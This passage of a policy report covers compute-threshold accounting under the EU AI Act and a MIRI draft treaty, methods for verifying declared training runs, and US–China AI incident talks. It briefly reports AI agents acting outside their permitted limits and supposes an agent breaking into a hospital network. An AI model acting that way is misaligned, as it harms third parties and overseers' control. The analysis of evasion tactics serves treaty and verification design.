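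Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

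In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), these requests followed several incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October. The requests alone do not establish that anyone broke the law.

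It isn't entirely clear how binding the requests for information were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". A company need not answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, as opposed to a model, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission can require documents about models under a different article, so the exemption from answering may not apply to them.

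The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying on companies' results. But neither set of requests appears to have concerned FLOP totals, so the counting rules have probably not yet faced a serious challenge.

### What goes into the total

The Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model produces. The Commission's general rule is that a company should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The exceptions matter as much as the rule:

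| Use of computing | Counted toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's later training of the same model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
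| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the "teacher" model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |

Some of these exceptions would be risky in a treaty that bans large runs. A developer could train a teacher with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a student with slightly less, and keep both under MIRI's limit of 10^24. It could also publish a synthetic dataset and leave the compute used to generate it out of the count. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to tell whether a model generated it, which is reasonable for a developer who finds the data online but a poor reason to exempt the one who produced it.

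A company may estimate its total from hardware, using the formula given earlier, or from the model's design. For many large language models, the second method is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the same chip assumptions as before, 1,000 H100s would need about 23 days. If a declared total matches one estimate but not the other, a regulator can ask the company to explain the difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declaration. The Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

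### Four permitted runs or one banned model

Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then post-trains it three times with 0.9 × 10^23 each. Under the MIRI draft, each of the four steps needs approval in advance, but none exceeds the limits of 10^24 for a training run and 10^23 for post-training. Added together, they do:

8 × 10^23 + 3 × (0.9 × 10^23) = 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP

The definitions support the developer's government. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, pre-training is "the training run by which" a model's parameters are first optimised, and post-training is "a training run executed after" it. Each step is therefore a run, and Article IV limits "any training run". The government could also cite MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which allows people to continue post-training models that already exceed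 10^24 FLOP, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. If earlier compute always counted, R1 would be over the limit before any post-training began.

A rival government would first cite the drafters' notes, which say the thresholds refer to "the total operations used to train an AI". This AI took 1.07 × 10^24 operations. MIRI also summarised the rule in May 2026 as a ban on "any training above" 10^24 FLOP, without mentioning separate runs. The drafters' figure for R1 supports this reading too. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training the base version of V3, so the figure almost certainly includes V3's pre-training.

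Under an intermediate reading, the three rounds of post-training count together but separately from pre-training. The table gives the running totals in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| After this step | Each step alone | All post-training (limit 1) | Whole model (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| First post-training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| Second post-training | 0.9 | 1.8, over | 9.8 |
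| Third post-training | 0.9 | 2.7, over | 10.7, over |

Counting each step alone fits the definitions best, but it would let a developer add a hundred more rounds of 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting the whole model fits the purpose better. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has ambiguities and that negotiators would need more precise definitions. At least American and Chinese inspectors must approve each step in writing, so disagreement over how to count would probably come up before the second or third round instead of years later.

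The EU method gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and counts any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, regardless of how much time passes between stages or whether the model is released in between. A treaty could use this rule for new models. For R1 and other models already above the limit, it would have to start counting from the day the agreement took effect, or else it would ban even the smallest update.

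The Commission has settled how to count post-training by the original developer, but not by other companies. Another company becomes the provider of a modified model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 2.67 × 10^23 FLOP. One round of post-training falls well short of that, while three rounds by the same company total 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just over it. The criterion refers to "the modification", and the guidelines don't specify whether three rounds count as one modification or three.

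If the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a single round would make the company a provider. Two companies doing the same work on identical models could have different duties because only one knew or could estimate the original figure.

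The European Commission deliberately set the one-third criterion high. According to its *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and then mostly have to document their own changes. This spares small firms unnecessary paperwork. In a treaty that banned large training runs, the same leniency would let a developer evade the ban by passing its model to a different friendly company for each round of training.

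### Attempts during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, and a scoring program grades them. Only the weight adjustments that follow change the model. Producing the attempts is inference, which can easily account for most of the computation.

The formula above shows why. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If it keeps one attempt in ten, it spends 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 on training. Suppose the training part of such a round comes to 0.5 × 10^23 FLOP:

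generation = 0.5 × 10^23 × 20 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67 × 10^23 FLOP

total ≈ 2.17 × 10^23 FLOP

The round uses half of MIRI's post-training limit if the attempts are not counted, and more than twice the limit if they are. The developer's government could argue that a training run is a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and that writing an answer does not optimise them. A rival government could reply that the definition lists reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", in which a model practises against itself, and that neither can happen without attempts. The rival seems to have the better argument, because the draft defines the run as the whole process.

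The EU would probably include attempts made during reinforcement learning when checking a model against 10^25 FLOP, though none of the examples in the guidelines mentions them. In the closest example, a company that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. For models without systemic risk, the Commission also uses a narrower measure, which covers only compute that contributes "directly" to changes in the parameters. A company could argue that discarded attempts don't. It is also unclear whether a company must count the compute used to run the scoring program on millions of attempts. It may leave out the compute used to train the program, but the exclusion doesn't mention running it.

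Erben and colleagues warned that self-play and similar methods depend heavily on inference-style computation and blur the stages of a model's development. They proposed counting everything that contributes directly to parameter updates unless it is on a list of exclusions. That sensibly puts the burden on whoever wants an exception, but negotiators would still have to agree on what "directly" means. They also acknowledged that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

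### A run divided among companies or countries

A French company and a Japanese company might train one model together, each contributing 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is above MIRI's limit. Under Article IV, a party may not permit any entity in its jurisdiction to conduct a run that large, but France and Japan could each say that its own company conducted only half of one.

The better reading is that both companies conducted the whole run, because a single process optimises a single set of parameters, and the draft already counts chips that work on a job together as one cluster, wherever they are. But Article IV requires each country to report runs in its own jurisdiction and has no procedure for joint runs. The CTB, the technical body that receives the reports, might get two notices of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and have to work out that they describe the same model.

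The limit is harder to apply if the companies train separate copies and average the weights afterwards. Each copy comes from a complete run under the limit, and averaging takes very little computing. Averaging may not count as training under the draft, since it doesn't involve learning from data. The EU's rule for this case counts the computing behind all the merged weights, so the total is again 1.2 × 10^24. A treaty could adopt that rule almost word for word.

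The EU's way of deciding who is responsible would be less useful for a treaty on training. The duties fall on the provider, roughly the company or body that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. For a consortium, this is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself, and the European Commission decides case by case. The location of the chips doesn't matter, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Duties under a training treaty can't depend on a sale, because the most dangerous model may be one its developer never releases. The EU rules cover a model used only inside a company if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helped its developer with research might not be covered.

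### Who has the last word

The Commission's counting rules are not law. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and until it does, the Commission enforces its own reading. A company that counts its post-training compute separately can defend that method in court. If it loses, it must comply and may have to pay a fine, and the Act continues to apply to everyone else.

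The United States and China would have no such court above them. Under the MIRI draft, the final decision belongs to a Council on which both have a veto, so a disagreement over 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP could remain unresolved while each accused the other of bad faith. The EU's experience is evidence that officials can write workable counting rules and revise them within months, but not that rival governments would accept each other's totals. The Commission supervises companies, which report their own totals, and France and Germany don't inspect each other's training runs. Governments would also have more reason to understate their totals than companies do, because a high total would lead to a ban rather than extra duties.

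The guidelines that the European Commission approved in July 2025 refer readers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but paragraph 115 is about enforcement, and the definition is in paragraph 118. The Commission can correct this error whenever it likes, but in a treaty between rivals, the government that benefited from such an error could refuse to correct it.

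## Checking a declared training run without exposing its secrets

Two rival governments could agree on how to count FLOP and still not believe each other's totals. Reading the developer's code, data and weights would resolve the doubt but expose the developer's secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm that a training run happened as declared while revealing little more than "yes" or "no" to the inspecting side. They usually call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

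### A scheme from 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a scheme that much of this work builds on. A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a piece of the weights. Under the scheme, the chip's built-in software interrupts the work at random moments, copies that piece to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash, so the verifier can hold a record that identifies the weights without seeing them.

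The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors later choose some of the developer's chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of a run that would have led to the hashed weights. Each chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of values, and Shavit thought it plausible that a developer could hardly arrive at those values except through the original training.

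The number of chips to inspect depends on how much of the developer's stock the forbidden run used. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and has kept 1,000 of them on a banned run for 30 days since it passed the limit. (Snapshots from before that point prove nothing, because the developer could still have stopped.) If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 1 − e^−3 ≈ 95 percent chance of logging at least one in that month. A chip chosen at random then has a 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95 percent chance of holding evidence. For a 90 percent chance of finding some, inspectors need:

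ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 241 chips

Small runs are much harder to detect. Shavit estimated that detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspectors is inversely proportional to the size of the run to be detected, so enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 on the same assumptions.

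Shavit left several problems unsolved, and the hardest is ruling out a forged transcript. Jia and colleagues developed proof of learning in 2021 for disputes about who owns a model. It re-runs parts of the training, but other researchers found ways to fool it. A government hiding a banned run would be a stronger opponent, since it would know the true transcript and might use more computing for the forgery than for the original run. Climate modellers and other scientists also use AI chips, so the scheme would have to exempt some chips until inspectors could reliably tell such work from training.

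### Six layers and a shared data centre

By 2025, researchers were designing schemes that wouldn't depend on any one method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, describes six layers of verification. It defines a layer as a set of mechanisms that could verify an agreement by itself, so each additional layer is a backup.

The first layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved software. Confidential computing, which uses the sealed areas described in the first section, runs an approved program on several parties' encrypted data and signs the result. A chip could use these features to certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. This gives the most direct view of what a chip computed, but the developer physically controls the chip, and manufacturers usually can't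 repair hardware flaws after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

The second and third layers attach separate devices to the chips. In the second, network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and analysts check whether the declared work would have produced it. In the third, analog sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals to check whether the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did. Sensors can't identify a model, so selected work is also re-run on secured chips to test whether the declaration is genuine. Operators can add many of these devices to existing data centres. However, a small margin of error might require a device for every chip, or millions in total, and the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the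 chips.

The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would have all employees regularly visit a building that the verifier secures, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant. Interviewers would put narrow, agreed questions to staff, who might struggle to keep a false story consistent. Intelligence agencies would look for evidence without the other side's help. These layers need little new technology, and many people work on a frontier model and could be witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could confine a violation to a small, loyal team, which can do more as AI takes over engineering work.

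The layers are probably less independent than they look. Both kinds of attached device need secured chips to analyse what they record, so a compromised analysis centre could weaken two layers at once.

Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and running confidential tests in a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the agreement covers even secret military and intelligence uses. Under these difficult conditions, they estimate that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years.

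A shared data centre could work if each side guards against what it fears from the other. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips so that the developer can't rig the results. The developer's side controls the surrounding space, checks people as they leave and limits how much data goes out so that the verifier can't take the model.

### One check from start to finish

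Suppose an American developer declares the run described in the first section, which used 50,000 chips for 90 days, and China wants to check it. The developer has divided the run into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each and saved a checkpoint at the end of every segment.

Before training, the developer hashes the code, the settings and the data in order, and gives the hashes to China. It adds a hash of each checkpoint during the run. If it later substituted different data, that data wouldn't match the hash China already holds. The starting weights must come from an agreed random-number generator. Shavit included this rule so that a developer couldn't present the later part of a long run as a new one. Post-training starts from trained weights, so its record would have to lead back to a declared pre-training run.

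Next, the two governments select 300 segments at random. They must do this after the commitment, or the developer would know which records needed to be genuine. Neither side should control the choice, so each can commit to a secret number and then reveal it, and the two numbers together determine the selection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses this kind of "coin flip" in its design for a network tap.

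The developer then takes the code, data and checkpoints for the selected segments into the shared data centre. Software there confirms that they match the hashes, loads the checkpoint from the start of each segment and trains the model on the same data. Three hundred segments are 3 percent of the run, so repeating them would take about 1,500 chips of the same kind 90 days.

The software compares the recomputed weights with the ones the developer declared. They may well differ slightly. Chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so small differences appear and grow as training continues. The segment passes if the distance between the two sets of weights is below an agreed tolerance, ε:

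‖W_declared − W_recomputed‖ < ε

The check must start from the developer's own checkpoint. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training, two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models, so a fresh run would give China nothing to compare.

Finally, the shared data centre releases only a limited result. China might learn that all 300 segments matched and that the declared total was below the limit, but nothing about the data or the model's design. Fixed tests reveal the least, but they can't follow up on something odd. Human auditors can, though they see more. Baker and colleagues also suggest using AI auditors, if they become reliable enough, because operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards.

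A match shows that the recorded data and settings lead to the recorded weights, but not that the chips actually followed this record, since a developer might construct a false one that passes. Baker and colleagues list further tests against forgery, such as checking whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments, and no theory guarantees that they catch every forgery. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult to check because the model generates its own training data as it goes, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. The method therefore suits pre-training best.

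### The sampling arithmetic

Suppose 1 percent of the segments are false, meaning that the chips were doing something else at the time. Each random choice misses the false segments with probability 0.99, so the chance that 300 choices find at least one is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance is much lower:

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26 percent

Inspectors would need about 3,000 samples to get back to 95 percent. The length of the log hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample.

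One percent sounds small, but 1 percent of this run is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than MIRI would allow for an entire pre-training run. The number of samples should therefore depend on the smallest forbidden run that could hide in the log:

| Forbidden work hidden in a log of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Share of the log | Samples for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU threshold) | 6.25% | 47 |
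| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's main limit) | 0.625% | 478 |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI's post-training limit) | 0.0625% | about 4,800 |

The last row would require recomputing nearly half of the 10,000 segments. The developer could divide the run into shorter segments, but would then have to store more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. This overhead matters because, as Shavit observed, developers would comply much more readily if it were 1 percent of their training costs than if it were 20 percent.

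These figures assume that the developer couldn't predict the selection and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes only half of the false segments, the chance of catching a developer who falsified 1 percent of the log falls from 95 to 78 percent. The figures also assume that the log is complete. If the chips did extra work that the developer never recorded, every sample could still match because the recorded segments were genuine. At declared sites, compute accounting and the attached devices have to detect such work.

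### Chips outside the log

Sampling reveals nothing about chips in a building the developer never declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on chips already under supervision than on bringing new chips under supervision or finding hidden ones.

The main tool for new chips is tracking them from the factory, as in the MIRI draft. Shavit proposes holding whoever last had a missing chip responsible for it, and recording each chip's number and final owner in a register that all the governments trust. Inspectors could then visit sites at random to confirm that the listed owner still has the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to be technically sufficient today, partly because only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips and only ASML makes the most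 advanced lithography machines.

Chips sold before the register existed remain the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings, though it searched only for large buildings. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million chips might still be missing from the count, enough for twenty clusters of 50,000.

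Governments would have to look for hidden clusters with satellites, other national technical means and informants. The MIRI drafters thought intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment helps make a data centre of that size easier to spot, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on its building. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten also arrive at 10,000, but acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody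 is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Combining methods improves the odds. Koopmanschap and Barten identify ten kinds of measure in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, which Wasil and colleagues published in 2024:

- satellite images
- aerial images
- monitoring of power use
- whistleblower protection
- financial intelligence
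- detection of illegal chip trading
- a register of chip locations
- inspections of chip factories
- on-site inspectors
- challenge inspections

Few of these methods need new technology, and one may detect a site that another misses. A building that looks ordinary from above may still be identifiable through its suppliers, bank payments or electricians. But the evidence will often be indirect, and a government can't tell from an unusual payment how many FLOP someone has used.

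### What exists in 2026

The methods that would protect secrets best are still mostly research projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a feasibility survey, rates both recomputation and transcript checks as needing further research and development. It found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could start.

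*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working system for training records. The platform runs a training job, records hashes during the run, and signs a document that outsiders can check for later changes. So far it handles only classification and numerical prediction, using tables and images. Developers also submit their model and data to the platform, which an American laboratory would be very unlikely to do if China helped run it.

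Cankaya and colleagues have published a detailed design for a network tap, but they have not yet built it or tested it on real equipment. The gateway device would intercept every data link between a data centre and the outside world, hash the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier. Passive optical splitters would let each side observe the other's processors, so neither would have to trust a chip the other supplied. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour.

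The software simulation of the device handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built comparable traffic-filtering devices that work at that speed, so this gap is probably not the main obstacle. The larger limitation is that the device would check only what leaves a data centre, so other instruments would have to detect undeclared training inside it.

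| Method | State of development | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | On sale, and tried in a UK pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic | Designs that can withstand a hostile government |
| Network taps | Detailed design and software simulation | A demonstration device, then expert attempts to defeat it |
| Power and other sensors | Ordinary electricity meters exist | Converting readings into reliable amounts of computing |
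| Recomputation | Small experiments | Tests for forged records, and a shared data centre |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Long used in other fields | Access to staff and protection from retaliation |
| Chip register | Could extend existing export-control records | Finding chips sold before it began |

Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published in September 2026, suggests that checks on exported chips would test methods for later AI agreements while improving enforcement of export controls now. However, it rates one of the simplest checks, comparing a buyer's declared use of chips with its line of business, as relatively established and not invasive, but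 low in effectiveness.

### Results that two governments could read differently

If hardware noise pushes one in 1,000 correctly reported segments beyond the tolerance, the same arithmetic gives a developer who has falsified nothing a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 samples. China could treat that failure as a breach, while the United States could dismiss it as noise. A wider tolerance would cause fewer false alarms but let more forgeries through, so the parties must decide which error they would rather risk.

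The parties could agree to re-run any segment that fails. If failures were random and independent, the chance of an honest segment failing twice would be one in a million. But a systematic difference, such as a different type of chip in the shared data centre, could produce the same failure again, and each side could blame the other's hardware.

Engineers may be able to remove much of the noise. Cankaya and colleagues say that many systems already produce identical results during inference when they use the same hardware and software and group requests in the same way. It is less clear how well this works for training, although Baker and colleagues note that random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in some experiments. A treaty that required reproducible settings would make a mismatch harder to excuse, but those settings could also slow training.

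Missing records are also likely to cause disputes. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure about every hour, or one for every four or five segments. In a sample of 300, roughly 60 segments might contain an interruption, and some could lack part of their record. An honest operator would consider such gaps normal, but a suspicious government would notice that hardware failure is also the easiest way to explain a deleted record. Agreeing on an expected failure rate and requiring operators to keep broken parts for inspection would help.

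Utilisation can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the 50,000 chips ran at 40 percent utilisation and the developer declared every operation. If China assumes that a competent developer would have reached 50 percent, it will calculate that the declared work needed only 86.4 million of the site's 108 million chip-hours. The other 21.6 million would look unexplained, though the developer may just have been inefficient. At 50 percent utilisation, those chip-hours would be enough for a run of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, but recognise that this would transfer technology between rivals.

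Verifiers may want to keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that developers can't prepare for them. A developer who fails a secret test could reasonably object that the treaty never mentioned it. The parties could publish the tests that count as proof of a violation and use the secret ones only as grounds for further questions.

The narrow result makes all these disputes harder to settle. If only the word "fail" leaves the shared data centre, the developer can't show a third government what went wrong without revealing the secrets the system is meant to protect. The parties could agree in advance to release a little more after a failure, such as the size of the mismatch and the result of a second run. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more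 intrusive checks of limited scope, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties. The MIRI draft's power-off rule is much less gradual and could shut down a site as soon as the technical body decided that its doubts were too great.

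## Proposals for a United States–China agreement

The checks described so far would matter most between the United States and China, but neither government has publicly accepted any of them. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Two proposals from August 2026 would go further. One would give each government notice of the other's large training runs without limiting those runs. The other would place each country's inspectors inside the other's AI companies to enforce a slowdown.

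### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have described their AI dialogue differently. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington made no similar announcement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American administration, places the first talks in November.

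The two governments also use different names for the arrangement. The White House calls it the "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claims that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the arrangement the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

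The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas the MIRI draft uses "superintelligence" for AI that could destroy humanity. If the English text of a treaty limited "super intelligence" and the Chinese text limited "artificial intelligence", and both were equally authoritative, the parties could disagree about whether the treaty covered an ordinary chatbot. A shared definition would prevent this more reliably than using the same term.

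The incident channel is separate from the dialogue. The White House announcement didn't give a starting date or say which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

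Both sides confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether they met that day or what they agreed. The White House gave the deadline for the meeting as November, but United Daily News reported an agreement to meet in the fourth quarter, which would also allow a December meeting.

The leaders' understanding on military AI has similar gaps. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi's more general wish to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that American officials had not explained whether a commander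 could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year. Their militaries discussed crisis communications in early November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents had progressed slowly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress was slow even though accidents between ships and aircraft are a much more familiar subject than AI, so a channel for AI incidents may also take a while to work.

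### What would count as an incident

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company notices after 40 minutes and shuts the agent down before any equipment fails. It isn't obvious whether the United States should tell China.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* would probably disagree about whether the break-in qualifies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent a likely trigger, so it would qualify under his view. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts a hospital. By that standard, the United States would not have to report the 40 minutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes unexpected behaviour during research as well as deliberate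 attacks.

A duty to report a "national security incident" would be even less clear, because the phrase doesn't specify whose security counts. American officials could argue that the break-in never threatened the United States, while Chinese officials could reply that any foreign intrusion into a hospital threatens China. An American agency might also classify the details because it considered the incident a security matter, and refuse to share them.

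The governments could also disagree about misuse. If a criminal downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, Washington may expect a warning from Beijing. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Bessent has blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks in general. But the Chinese developer may not know who downloaded the model, and China could reasonably argue that the attack was not its incident. According to Minh Phương (2026) in *Trung Quốc*, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi objected in November to stretching the concept of security in relations between the countries.

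Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described similar problems in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking with people involved in the negotiations. It reported that the November round was meant to work on a shared definition of "major risk" and on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences if a government fails to report, which would make reporting more like a treaty duty than the use of a hotline.

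Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can report only what it knows. Without such rules, a company could wait two months to tell its government about a break-in. If the agreement required notice within 24 hours of "becoming aware", it would also have to specify whether the 24 hours begin when the company or the government finds out. Starting when the company finds out seems better, because a government could otherwise delay its duty to report by not asking companies about incidents.

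### Advance warning of large training runs

The incident channel would operate after something had gone wrong. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence and foreign policy, considers an agreement that would give warning much earlier. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on covered chips. Such a run would be illegal unless its developer declared it and allowed monitoring, but the agreement would not limit its size. The author uses this agreement as a demanding test case for verification, and acknowledges that a real one would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

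National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show whether they have been altered. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

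Warning of a training run could help prevent a hasty reaction to the resulting model. If the United States learned only after a model's release that China had overtaken it, it might rush its own development and cut back on safety work. Earlier notice would give it time to ask questions or prepare defences.

How much time depends on what "in advance" means. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the notice period is 30 days. An American developer plans the run from the first section, which lasts 90 days and reaches 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run passes the threshold after:

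10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

"Advance declaration of a run above the threshold" could reasonably mean that the developer must declare the run 30 days before it starts, or 30 days before it crosses the threshold. For a 90-day run that crosses the threshold on day 58, the first reading gives China 120 days' notice before the run ends, while the second gives it as little as 62.

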